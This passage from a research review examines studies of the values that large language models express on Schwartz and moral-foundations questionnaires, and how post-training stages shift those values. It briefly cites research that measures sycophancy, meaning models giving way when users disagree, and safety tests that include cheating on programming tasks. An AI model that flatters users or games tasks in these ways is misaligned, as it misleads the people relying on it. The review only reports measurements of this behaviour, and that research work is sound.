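In *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024) gave the 57-item PVQ-RR to Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in August 2023. Each chatbot completed the form ten times. The team centred the scores and compared them with the median of 49 cultural groups totalling 53,472 people. All four chatbots scored higher than the human median on universalism and lower on achievement, power and face (protecting one's public image). All except GPT-3.5 also scored higher on self-direction. They split on benevolence and conformity, with some above the median and some below.

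Rozen and colleagues note that people across cultures tend to rate benevolence (caring for those close to them) highly. A chatbot could therefore rank benevolence second among the ten values and still fall below the human median.

Hadar-Shoval and colleagues also gave unusual instructions. They told each chatbot that its creators had designed it with a certain personality style, then asked how well each portrait matched the personality those creators wanted. The answers may therefore reflect what a chatbot has learned about its developer's intentions, which may differ from how it would describe itself. A second wording gave consistent results, but it differed only slightly from the first.

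GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are the only two versions of one family in that study. GPT-4 scored significantly above people on self-direction and significantly below them on societal security, while GPT-3.5 did neither. This may reflect a move away from conservation values or only a difference in consistency, because the test depends on how much a model's scores vary between runs as well as on their average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two versions both average 0.4 above the human median over ten runs. If the first version's runs have a standard deviation of 0.2, its test statistic is 0.4 ÷ (0.2 ÷ √10) = 6.3. If the second version's runs have a standard deviation of 0.6, its statistic is 2.1, which is below the study's threshold of 2.53, so only the first version would count as different from people.

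Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the 40-item PVQ to three newer models, Gemini 2.0, ChatGPT 4o and DeepSeek R1, and grouped the ten values into Schwartz's four higher-order groups. Self-transcendence, which combines universalism and benevolence, ranked highest in all three models. In Segerer's regression, the odds of a higher rating were about 3.5 times as great for a self-transcendence portrait as for an openness portrait. Self-enhancement, which combines power and achievement, was rated lower than openness, but for Gemini and ChatGPT the difference could have been due to chance.

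DeepSeek rated self-enhancement much lower than the other two models did. The estimated extra effect cuts the odds of a higher rating to about an eighth, but the interval is so wide that the true effect could be slight. The result fits Segerer's expectation that a model trained largely on Chinese text would favour collectivist values, but DeepSeek's written reasons suggest a different explanation. Asked about a person who wants to impress others, it replied that as an AI it had no personal goals or ambitions. Gemini also denied a personal desire to impress, but chose "a little like me" on the grounds that its developers judge it by its performance. The two models described themselves in similar ways but gave different ratings. A developer could produce the same drop in achievement and power between two versions by training the newer one to deny having ambitions.

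*STONIC* (2026) ranks the full set of values for open-weight models. On the 40-item PVQ, averaged over 14 model configurations, self-direction scored highest (+0.84), followed by universalism (+0.81) and benevolence (+0.70). Power scored lowest at −1.64, a full point below conformity, the next lowest. The top three scores are too close for their order to mean much.

Two other projects replace the questionnaire with their own test material. Universalism, benevolence, security and self-direction also rank highest in Value Compass, a set of benchmarks whose results include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while stimulation, hedonism and power rank lower. *Value Portrait* (2025) tested 44 models on realistic items linked to the 21-item PVQ. Most of the models favoured benevolence, security and self-direction.

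| Study | Models | Highest values | Lowest values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadar-Shoval and colleagues | Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Universalism, relative to people | Power, achievement and face, relative to people |
| Segerer | Gemini 2.0, ChatGPT 4o, DeepSeek R1 | Universalism and benevolence combined | Power and achievement combined, clearly so only in DeepSeek |
| *STONIC* | 14 open-weight configurations | Self-direction, universalism, benevolence | Power, conformity, tradition |
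| Value Compass | Several, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Universalism, benevolence, security, self-direction | Power, hedonism, stimulation |
| *Value Portrait* | 44 models | Benevolence, security, self-direction | Not reported |

Power's low position is the most consistent result, although Segerer groups power with other values, so its separate score is not visible. Universalism's high position is less consistent: it is near the top when a model rates Schwartz's portraits, but it is not among the leaders in *Value Portrait*. *STONIC* also measured values in three ways without the questionnaire. Universalism came sixth, sixth and ninth, while power came last in two and eighth in the other. Schwartz's portraits state openly what a person cares about, so a model can easily recognise which answer sounds admirable. This may raise universalism's score more than a realistic situation does.

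*Value Portrait* contains a small hint of change among OpenAI's models. The reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini, released in late 2024 and early 2025, scored significantly higher on benevolence than the average of OpenAI's other GPT models. They differ from those models in reasoning and size, so their higher scores may have nothing to do with release date. The study also found that larger models in a family distinguish more sharply between the ten values, which smaller models score similarly. A family whose later releases are larger would therefore seem to develop stronger priorities over time.

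### Do a model's values form Schwartz's circle?

Two models can rank the ten values in the same order but differ in how those values correlate. Rozen and colleagues tested whether values correlate in models as they do in people, where neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle rise and fall together. They found that this depends on the prompt.

The researchers tested GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two sizes of Gemma 2, running each model 300 times with each of five prompts. The basic prompt asked only how much each portrait was "like you". The other four gave the model someone to imitate: a title and surname, a set of demographic details, a short character sketch that the model had written itself, or a person who holds a particular value. The last of these, called the Value Anchor prompt, might tell the model to answer as a person who is "obeying all rules and laws", a phrase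 from a separate questionnaire about the same 19 values.

For each set of 300 runs, the researchers calculated the correlation between every pair of the 19 values, then placed the values on a flat map so that strongly correlated ones sat close together. Human answers mapped this way form a rough circle. To compare the two maps, they rotated and shifted the model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible, then added up the squared distances between each value's two positions, so identical maps would give a total of zero.

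The basic prompt did not produce human-like correlations between values. The Value Anchor prompt closely reproduced Schwartz's circle of values, and its average ranking of the values was close to the human one.

The basic prompt had little chance of succeeding because a correlation can only be measured if ratings vary between runs. If a model rates tradition 3 and stimulation 4 in all 300 runs, the correlation between them is undefined. At temperature 0 the runs are nearly identical, and at the study's other setting, 0.7, they differ mainly by chance. The Value Anchor prompt adds systematic variation. For example, asking the model to imitate a rule-follower directly raises its conformity rating, but the prompt doesn't mention tradition or stimulation. If tradition rises and stimulation falls in that run, the model must have learned which values people tend to hold together.

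The circle is therefore good evidence that models have learned how human values are organised, but much weaker evidence about the values a model expresses when nobody assigns it a character. It is also a poor measure of change between versions under the basic prompt, since a newer model that gives more uniform answers would show a weaker circle even if its ratings hadn't changed. Rozen and colleagues report similar results for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, the predecessors of GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, so the results depended on the prompt in at least two generations of models.

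Hadar-Shoval and colleagues, who did not assign characters to their four chatbots, reached a more favourable conclusion. They pooled 40 questionnaires from the chatbots and reported correlations similar to those in Schwartz's theory. Their table only partly supports this. The theory predicts that neighbouring values on the circle correlate positively, but only four of the ten neighbouring pairs clearly do: stimulation with hedonism (.78), hedonism with achievement (.75), conformity with tradition (.62) and benevolence with universalism (.45). Three are clearly negative: self-direction with stimulation (−.47), security with conformity (−.46) and tradition with benevolence (−.41). The other three, including achievement with power, are close to zero. Because the questionnaires come from only four chatbots, the correlations probably reflect differences between the chatbots more than any structure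 within one of them.

### Following GPT, Qwen and Llama across releases

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive attempt to track Schwartz profiles over time. It tests 106 models, 23 closed and 83 open, and traces the GPT, Qwen (Alibaba) and Llama (Meta) families. It uses 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey covering religion, politics, economics and social life, and compares the models with about 95,000 people who answered the survey's 2017–2022 wave.

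Each model answered every question with each of 625 background descriptions. The backgrounds combine four features of a situation (economic conditions, social norms, risks to the community and social hierarchy), each at five levels. This makes about 150,000 questions per model.

Because the survey doesn't use Schwartz's portraits, the researchers used a majority vote among five AI models to decide which values each question measures. Each answer is worth between 0 and 1 point for every value assigned to the question. For example, "very important" might be worth 1 point, "rather important" 0.66, "not very important" 0.33 and "not at all important" 0. If the model being tested gives the first answer with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2, the question scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.66 = 0.93. A value's score is the average over its questions.

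The paper's main claim about generations is that value distributions become steadily denser as model families evolve. Its figures show each model as a cloud of points, and the clouds shrink from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4o (2024) to GPT-5 (2025). The Qwen and Llama clouds shrink similarly. The paper also lists 22 models' dispersion, which measures the size of each cloud, and their distance from the average person. The table shows the full-size GPT models on that list in order of release.

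| Model | Dispersion | Distance from human average | Three highest values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.099 | 1.079 | Stimulation, self-direction, hedonism |
| GPT-4o | 0.116 | 0.952 | Stimulation, universalism, achievement |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.080 | 1.027 | Stimulation, hedonism, self-direction |
| GPT-5 | 0.150 | 0.974 | Stimulation, hedonism, universalism |

GPT-5's answers are about 50% more dispersed than GPT-3.5-turbo's. Dispersion fell at GPT-4.1 and then nearly doubled, so the answers did not become steadily more concentrated. In the smaller versions, however, dispersion fell from 0.095 for GPT-4o mini to 0.065 for GPT-4.1 mini. The models' distance from people also rises and falls. GPT-5 is slightly closer to people than GPT-3.5-turbo is, but slightly further away than GPT-4o.

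The Qwen figures fit the claim a little better. Dispersion fell from 0.210 to 0.169 between Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B, and from 0.083 to 0.079 between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, but in both cases the newer model is also larger. The list includes only two Llama models, of different sizes. The two most dispersed models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.453) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.480), are recent and highly capable. There is no older Claude on the list, so we can't infer a trend from them, but they are evidence against the paper's argument that advanced models settle into a tight core of values. The closed models on the list average 0.186, while the paper reports 0.159, which is the average without Opus 4.6. The open models average 0.110, lower than either figure.

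### Do the figure and the table measure the same thing?

Zhang and colleagues use UMAP for both their figures and their dispersion scores. UMAP turns data with many dimensions into a flat map by keeping similar profiles close together. Dispersion is the size of an ellipse fitted to a model's points on that map, so the scores should fall with every generation if the points really move closer together.

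Much of the apparent contradiction arises because the GPT figure begins with GPT-2, which the dispersion list omits. GPT-2 is a small model from before OpenAI trained its models to follow instructions, so its cloud may be wide because it could barely handle the questions. A large contraction between GPT-2 and GPT-4o is compatible with a slight expansion between GPT-4o and GPT-5. The evidence therefore supports a change from early models to modern ones, but not the continuous process that the paper describes.

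The size of a model's cloud of points partly measures how far its answers move when the situation changes, because each point is the model's profile under one of the background descriptions. GPT-5 could be more dispersed than GPT-3.5-turbo because its answers depend more on whether the background describes poverty or a strict hierarchy, even if its values are no less settled.

Another problem is that UMAP does not reliably preserve distances or densities. The paper's appendix gives each model's distance from people on the flat map, while the distances in the main list appear to come from the original ten values. For the five GPT models with both figures, the two rankings are quite different, with a rank correlation of −0.3. GPT-4o is the closest of the five to people on the original values but the furthest on the map.

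Even on the map, no family moves in one direction. The table gives these distances for comparable models in order of release. The Qwen and Llama entries are base models, which had no post-training.

| Line | Distance from people on the map, oldest to newest |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 4.1, 5, 5.1, 5.2 | 5.3, 4.8, 3.9, 6.7, 4.8 |
| Qwen 1, 1.5, 2.5, 3 (1.5–1.8 billion parameters) | 6.1, 6.6, 3.0, 1.3 |
| Qwen 1, 1.5, 2.5, 3 (7–8 billion) | 5.4, 7.1, 4.1, 5.6 |
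| Qwen 1, 1.5, 2.5, 3 (14 billion) | 6.1, 3.1, 6.4, 3.9 |
| Llama 1, 2, 3, 3.1 (7–8 billion) | 2.9, 4.0, 2.3, 1.7 |

By the distances in the appendix, the smallest Qwen models end up much closer to people in later generations, and the other two sizes show no steady trend. This conflicts with the appendix's description of later and larger Qwen models as progressively further from people. Llama also ends up closer. GPT-5.2 (4.83) is about as far from people as the smallest GPT-2 (4.82), but the distance changed a lot in between. The biggest jump in the GPT line was from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, both released in the same year. Size matters as much as generation, since the three Qwen2.5 models span most of the range of distances that Qwen covers over four generations.

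Zhang and colleagues are right that successive releases have different profiles and that researchers should always report a model's version, but their numbers don't show a consistent direction of change. The study also measured the spread of answers across the original ten values, which avoids the distortion a map can introduce, and found that answers from 11 of 21 models vary less than those from the population of any country. Reporting that spread for every generation, starting with GPT-2, would be a much better test of whether profiles have become more concentrated.

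The distances have another weakness, because they come from scores that the researchers did not centre. Suppose a model ranks the ten values exactly as the average person does but scores 0.3 higher on every one. Its distance from the average person is

√(10 × 0.3²) = 0.95,

almost the same as GPT-4o's 0.952. Some of the gap between models and people, and some of the movement between versions, could therefore come from a general readiness to call things important.

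### Why stimulation comes first in one study and near last in another

All six GPT models on the list, including the two mini versions, rank stimulation highest, and none has benevolence in its top three. But Value Compass places stimulation in its lowest group, and Segerer found that GPT-4o, one of the six, rates self-transcendence portraits highest. The difference probably comes from the instruments, since an unannounced change to the model is unlikely to have been this large.

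The likely cause is how the AI annotators assigned survey questions to values. One question is about how important friends are in the respondent's life, and all five annotators assigned it to stimulation and conformity. Schwartz's own questionnaires treat loyalty to friends as part of benevolence, and measure stimulation with portraits of people who like surprises and want an exciting life. A chatbot that calls friends very important thus gets a full point for stimulation without expressing any taste for adventure, and another for conformity, which conflicts with stimulation in Schwartz's theory. Centring isn't the cause, because subtracting a model's average from all its scores leaves their order unchanged.

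A few such assignments can change which value comes first, even when the model's answers stay the same. In an invented example, a model scores 1.0 on the friends question, 0.60 on each of three other stimulation questions and 0.65 on each of three benevolence questions. With friends counted as stimulation, stimulation scores (1.0 + 3 × 0.60) ÷ 4 = 0.70 and benevolence scores 0.65. Moving the friends question to benevolence lowers stimulation to 0.60 and raises benevolence to (1.0 + 3 × 0.65) ÷ 4 = 0.74.

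The human results point to the same problem. On the mapped scale, the average person's three highest values are universalism, power and conformity. On Schwartz's questionnaires, people consistently put power at or near the bottom, so the questions assigned to power must be at least partly measuring something else. The rankings for groups of people also don't always match the paper's descriptions. It describes its largest human cluster as high in stimulation and self-direction, but lists that cluster's top values as power, universalism and conformity.

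Zhang and colleagues treat a unanimous vote among the five annotator models as a sign of high confidence, but the models may agree on a wrong assignment because they share the same mistaken associations. The study also lists the values of four of the annotators (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6), so these models helped define the scale used to measure their own values.

A faulty mapping of questions to values affects comparisons between versions less, because every version answers the same questions and is scored the same way. If GPT-5's stimulation score differs from GPT-4o's, the two models answered some questions differently. The meaning of that change is uncertain, since it could reflect a stronger preference for novelty or a warmer view of friendship. Psychologists familiar with Schwartz's theory could reassign the 242 questions and recalculate the scores from the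 existing answers. As a second check, researchers could give the 40-item PVQ to the same GPT models, which would show directly whether universalism, benevolence and power have kept the same ranks from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5.2.

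## Which stage of training sets a model's value profile?

In open models, where researchers can test a model at any point in training, supervised fine-tuning usually changes the values a model expresses more than preference optimization does. Pretraining comes before both and teaches a model to tell moral concerns apart. Differences between two versions of a commercial model are much harder to trace to a particular stage, because companies change several things at once and publish little about them.

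### What happens at each stage

After pretraining, a model can only predict the next piece of text and does not yet answer as an assistant. If a researcher shows this base model Schwartz's portrait of someone who wants to be rich, followed by the six answer options, it gives each option a probability based on what followed similar passages in its training text. A different mix of books, news and web pages would therefore change its answer.

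In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with example replies and trains the model to make each reply more likely given its prompt. The examples can shift the model's survey answers even if none of them is about values. For example, if many replies deny that an AI has personal ambitions, the model may learn to answer "not like me at all" to the portrait of the person who wants to be rich.

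Preference optimization uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one as better. Three common methods are:

- **PPO (proximal policy optimization):** trains a separate reward model to predict which replies raters prefer, then trains the language model to write replies that score well. A penalty keeps it close to the fine-tuned model it started from.
- **DPO (direct preference optimization):** skips the reward model and makes the chosen reply more probable relative to the rejected one.
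- **SimPO (simple preference optimization):** resembles DPO but ignores the starting model, and mostly stops pushing once the chosen reply leads by a set margin.

For each pair of replies, DPO minimizes

loss = −log σ(β × (C − R)),

where C and R are the changes in the log-probability of the chosen and rejected replies since the stage began, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as C rises above R, so training strengthens whatever distinguishes the chosen reply. If both replies favour immigration and the chosen one is merely clearer, the model learns to write more clearly and its stance on immigration hardly moves.

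Some developers add a midtraining phase, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as any training between pretraining and post-training. The data for this phase often include text formatted as instructions and answers. A base model may therefore already have some of an assistant's habits, and comparing it with the finished model would then understate how much those habits affect the value profile.

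### How "Value Drifts" measures a change during training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four base models through post-training: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. They measured stances on contested topics rather than moral foundations or Schwartz values, so their results can't show whether loyalty or universalism scores would change in the same way.

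Their test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. At regular points in training, the model wrote five replies to each question. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each reply was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities for each topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

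They describe each change with two numbers:

- **Drift magnitude:** the probability of a stance at the end of a stage minus its probability at the start. If neutral replies to immigration questions go from 30% to 68%, the magnitude is +0.38.
- **Drift time:** the fraction of the stage's training steps that pass before the probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its eventual peak or low point. A drift time of 0.09 means that the change was nearly complete after 9% of the steps.

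### The effect of supervised fine-tuning

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on two datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots, and Alpaca contains task instructions and replies that an earlier OpenAI model generated. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral reply by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. The researchers saved the model only every 500 steps, roughly 8% of the run, so most of the shift had happened by about the first measurement. Alpaca barely changed neutrality (+0.01) but raised support for immigration by 0.15.

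The datasets lean the same way. Among examples related to the test topics, 72.3% of WildChat conversations were neutral and 67% of Alpaca examples were supportive. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model also became more neutral when fine-tuned on WildChat and more supportive when fine-tuned on Alpaca. The fine-tuning data therefore mattered more for these stances than the base model did.

WildChat also makes it harder to attribute a model's values to supervised fine-tuning, because its replies came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already trained with human preferences. Fine-tuning on those replies can copy the effects of GPT-3.5's preference optimization. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of WildChat's neutral examples and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. They trace the refusals to GPT-3.5.

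### The effect of preference optimization

The team then trained the fine-tuned models with PPO, DPO and SimPO on about 61,000 pairs from each of two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They conclude that this stage causes little or no drift. The table shows the change in support on three topics after training on UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
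| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change action | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Several of these changes are too large to call minimal. SimPO raised support for immigration by 0.18, slightly more than the 0.15 increase from supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca. The figures support the weaker conclusion that preference optimization usually shifts stances less than fine-tuning on WildChat does.

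Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small drifts to the data. In most pairs, the chosen and rejected replies take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style, so training does little to favour one stance over another. To test this, they built a dataset of paired replies with a large gap in values. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote one supportive and one opposing reply to each of 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics. They marked the supportive replies as better in one condition and the opposing replies as better in the other.

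The next table shows how far each algorithm moved the smallest Llama model, already fine-tuned on WildChat, towards the rewarded stance. The figures are averages over the 11 topics.

| Algorithm | Supportive replies rewarded | Opposing replies rewarded | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.05 | 0.0000005 |
| DPO | +0.42 | +0.49 | 0.00001 |
| SimPO | +0.17 | +0.01 | 0.0000005 |

The same data can evidently change a model's stances a lot or hardly at all, depending on the training algorithm. The researchers attribute the differences to the algorithms' formulas. PPO penalizes any move away from the starting model. They argue that DPO strengthens a stance the model already holds but only partly reverses one it holds firmly. On immigration, DPO raised support by 0.53 when it rewarded support, and raised opposition by 0.46 when it rewarded opposition. The abortion results fit their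 explanation less well, because DPO raised opposition by 0.90, slightly more than the 0.84 it added to support.

DPO's greater effect may also come partly from its learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Bhatia and colleagues followed common practice for each algorithm, which gave DPO a rate 20 times higher than the other two. The ranking also changes with the starting model. In another set of their results, PPO raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54 and DPO by only 0.31. The experiment shows that the choice of algorithm and settings matters, but not that DPO always moves values most.

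### Can a later stage undo an earlier one?

Companies often train a model in several rounds, so the order of the rounds may matter too. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested this with American opinion surveys. They picked multiple-choice questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They then built training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

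Models exaggerated the imbalance in their training data. A model trained on mostly Democratic answers agreed with Democrats even more often than those answers did, at least on questions the training had covered. In Llama 3.1 8B, a second round of supervised fine-tuning restored balance whatever the model's initial leaning, as long as each group supplied between 40% and 60% of the answers. DPO on balanced data barely changed the model's leaning, and restoring balance to a strongly partisan model with DPO required a clear majority of opposing answers. Some training sequences that included GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares the rewards of several sampled answers, could not restore balance with any mixture of answers.

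These results match Bhatia and colleagues' finding that supervised fine-tuning overwrites a model's leanings more easily than later methods do. They also suggest that two versions of a model could differ after identical preference optimization because they began it with different leanings.

The only comparable evidence from a commercial model family concerns safety. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models behaved much like the released ones on tests of refusals, unsafe replies, cheating at programming tasks and ethical dilemmas, though the team did not use value questionnaires. The team was surprised by the result and cautions that other model families and future versions of Gemini may differ.

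Two studies of other behaviour suggest something similar. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares training stages of the open Olmo 3 models on risky choices and finds no systematic effect of DPO or the reinforcement learning that follows it. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) follows 29 models from pretraining to release and records the questions on which each one gives way when a user disagrees. On a scale where the released model's own pattern scores 1, the typical base model's pattern scored 0.03. Post-training therefore set the pattern almost entirely, although the overall amount of giving way rose in some models and fell in others.

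### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

In their World Values Survey study of 106 models, Zhang and colleagues also compared base models with the instruction-tuned versions that companies release as assistants. Tuning moved the average profile in every pair and usually made a model's answers less varied. The direction depended on the model family. In early Llama models, tuning moved the profile in a direction far from the human average, and the deviation was smaller in Llama 3.1. In Qwen, tuning moved the profile almost straight towards the human average.

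The researchers conclude that the developer's tuning recipe determines the direction. Their comparison can't fully separate the recipe from the base model, because each model family has its own recipe and its own base model. They also measured direction on the same flattened map as their dispersion scores, so the direction may be distorted too. Some of the movement may also come from a model learning to answer questions at all. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by fine-tuning each base model to reply with an option number before scoring it.

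Zhang and colleagues also tried to change each of the ten Schwartz values in two small instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. Supervised fine-tuning produced a larger shift than DPO in 19 of the 20 cases, all but achievement in Qwen. This is the most direct evidence that the pattern in *Value Drifts* extends to Schwartz values. However, these experiments deliberately pushed each value as far as possible, which is not the goal of ordinary training.

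### Step-by-step reasoning

A profile can also shift without training if the model reasons before it answers. Zhang and colleagues asked models to think step by step and compared their scores with those from direct answers. On scales from 0 to 1, hedonism rose by 0.056 and achievement by 0.047, while power fell by 0.014. The rise in hedonism is equivalent to 0.28 points on the six-point scale of the Portrait Values Questionnaire.

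Their interpretation of this as a shift towards self-enhancement and conservation is too simple, because power, a central self-enhancement value, fell. Reasoning also made the models' answers 10% to 14% less sensitive to most of the background descriptions in the prompt, but 13% more sensitive to descriptions of risk to the community.

If a new reasoning model scores 0.05 higher on achievement than a predecessor that answered without reasoning first, the reasoning alone could account for the rise. The leading values in a profile often have such close scores that a shift of this size could also change their order. Most of the evidence comes from prompting ordinary models to reason, and models trained to reason may shift by different amounts.

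Reasoning can also hide a difference that training created, as in Kaplan's tests. In the opinion experiments by Liu and colleagues, models that answered directly exaggerated the imbalance in their training data, while models that reasoned first stayed close to the actual proportions. Two model versions trained on equally imbalanced data could therefore look different if only the newer one reasons.

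### How models represent the foundations before and after tuning

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied the internal calculations behind models' answers, which questionnaires don't measure. They compared seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families with their instruction-tuned versions. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations for about 200 short scenes per moral foundation. They then subtracted the average activations for other scenes from the average for care scenes to get a direction that represents care inside the model.

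Reddit posts that people had already labelled by foundation provide a check on these directions. If the care direction is meaningful, posts about care should lie further along it than a baseline of ordinary social conventions. This held for all five foundations in all seven base models. The separation ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations and was typically largest for authority and smallest for loyalty. The lower end is only slightly better than guessing, but the models had learned to distinguish the foundations to some degree before any post-training.

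Tuning changed these representations differently in each family:

- **Llama 3.1 8B:** separation for care grew by 0.35.
- **Mistral 7B:** separation for purity grew by 0.25.
- **Qwen2.5 7B:** separation shrank for all five foundations, by between 0.09 and 0.34.
- **Llama 3.1 70B:** no foundation changed by more than 0.14.

A model can distinguish purity violations sharply and still rate them as harmless, so stronger separation doesn't mean stronger endorsement. To test whether the directions affect answers, Yu and colleagues added them to a model's activations while it completed the MFQ-2. Adding more of a foundation's direction steadily raised that foundation's score in 68 of 70 cases. It also shifted answers to the 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire and to a question about political ideology. After tuning, the Qwen models responded less to this intervention, while Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral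 responded more. So post-training can change both how a model represents a foundation and how strongly that representation affects its answers.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that distinct directions for the moral foundations form early in pretraining in base models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The directions did not divide into the individualizing and binding groups that moral foundations theory predicts, although the test was too weak to rule out such a division. The most consistent pairing was care with purity.

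Kirgis found that care and purity ratings are correlated across finished models, and suspected that training against harmful output caused this. The same pairing also appears in models without such training, which suggests that it may come partly from the text they learned from. It could also be an artefact of the test sentences, which another language model wrote.

### Attributing a change between two commercial versions

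Post-training is the most likely cause when a new version of a commercial model has a different value profile. In open models, it can move stances by more than half of the scale, in a direction that depends on the post-training data. Models from the same developer also tend to have similar profiles, which is consistent with this explanation. But nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o comes from post-training, because the company also changed the pretraining data, the model size and probably the training methods.

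Even when post-training changes a model's values, its developers may not have intended the change. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four base models separately on each of 49 values from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, then tested them on 66 values. Training on one value regularly changed others. Similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted which ones changed (a correlation of 0.05), while similarity in the models' internal activations predicted it better (0.45). *Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) also reports that efforts to change one Schwartz value move others, sometimes by very different amounts even when the gain on the target value is the same. A drop in loyalty could therefore be a side effect of training for something else, which is also why Kirgis's honesty explanation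 is plausible but unproven.

A model can also pick up values from training data unrelated to them. Liu, Xu and colleagues had models with known political, educational or religious leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary tests of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics. They then trained smaller models on those answers, a process called distillation. The smaller models picked up the original models' leanings in every combination tested. If a company trains a new version of a model on text from another model, an audit of the training data for moral or political content could miss the source of a change in its values.

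An outsider can attribute a change in value profile to post-training with some confidence only if both versions share the same pretrained model and were tested with the same reasoning setting. If the pretrained model also changed, the outsider can conclude only that the new version as a whole has a different profile.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

To separate the effects of the base model and post-training, researchers would need combinations of the two that companies do not release. They would take an old and a new base model of the same size, then apply the old post-training to one copy of each and the new post-training to another. Suppose, with invented ratings, that the four resulting models rate loyalty violations as follows on the scale from 0 to 4.

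| Base model | Old post-training | New post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| New | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The public would see only the 0.7 drop from 2.0 to 1.3. The new post-training lowers the rating by 0.4 on the old base model and by 0.6 on the new one, for an average of 0.5. The new base model lowers it by 0.1 with the old post-training and by 0.3 with the new, for an average of 0.2. Post-training would therefore account for about five sevenths of the drop. The two causes also reinforce each other, since the new post-training lowers the rating more on the new base model than on the old one.

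Ai2's OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 would suit this experiment. Both have a version with about 7 billion parameters, and Ai2 publishes their training data and many intermediate checkpoints. Each of the four models should complete the MFQ-2, the Moral Foundations Vignettes and the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, with several wordings and with reasoning on and off. Testing after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference optimization would show how much each stage contributes to the post-training effect. Repeating each training run with different random seeds would show how much the scores vary by chance.

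The base models may not answer a questionnaire sensibly without some preparation. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues solved a similar problem by fine-tuning their base models on about 20,000 examples, from which they had removed anything relevant to the values under study. The same step would let researchers compare the old and new base models before their full post-training.

Further runs could change only the fine-tuning data, only the preference data or only the algorithm, with learning rates matched across algorithms. A commercial developer could do all of this with its own models. Google DeepMind has already built fine-tuned-only versions of two Gemini models, and could give both these and the released versions the questionnaires with little extra work.

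## Which human groups do the models' answers resemble?

When models answer questionnaires for themselves, their answers are closer to Americans' than to Chinese people's, and closer to those of educated, well-off and less religious Europeans than to those of other Europeans. But by one measure, most models differ more from every country than any two countries differ from each other.

### Three different tasks

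Researchers who compare models with human groups set them one of three tasks:

- **Answering for itself:** the model rates a statement, such as one about teaching children to be loyal to their country, without being told who it is.
- **Answering as a member of a group:** the researcher first tells the model that it is from China, say, or that it is a conservative. The model then rates the same statement.
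- **Estimating a group's answer:** the researcher asks how the average person in Egypt would rate the statement.

A model can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another. It might rate loyalty low for itself and still know that Egyptians rate it high. If it estimates their answers wrongly, that shows it knows too little about Egypt, not that its values differ from theirs. Papers sometimes confuse the two. Haslett and colleagues, for example, write that GPT models respond to the MFQ-2 more like people in Western countries, but the study they cite asked the models to estimate other people's answers. Only the first task directly shows whose values a model expresses by default.

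### Nearest to a group but still unlike it

A study that compares a model with two human groups will find that one is nearer, even if the model is far from both. In an invented example, Chinese respondents average 3.0 on care, Americans average 4.0 and a model scores 5.0. The model is closer to the Americans, but it differs from them as much as they differ from the Chinese. Kirgis's baseline respondents are all American, so the comparison can't show whether models are closer to people in another country.

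A group's average may also describe nobody in the group. If half of a country's people rate obedience 1 and the other half rate it 5, a model that answers 3 matches the country's average exactly but is two points away from every person in it. On a 36-item questionnaire, the problem remains even when opinion isn't split. Each person departs from the average on different items, so a model that gave the average answer to every item would be more typical than any real person.

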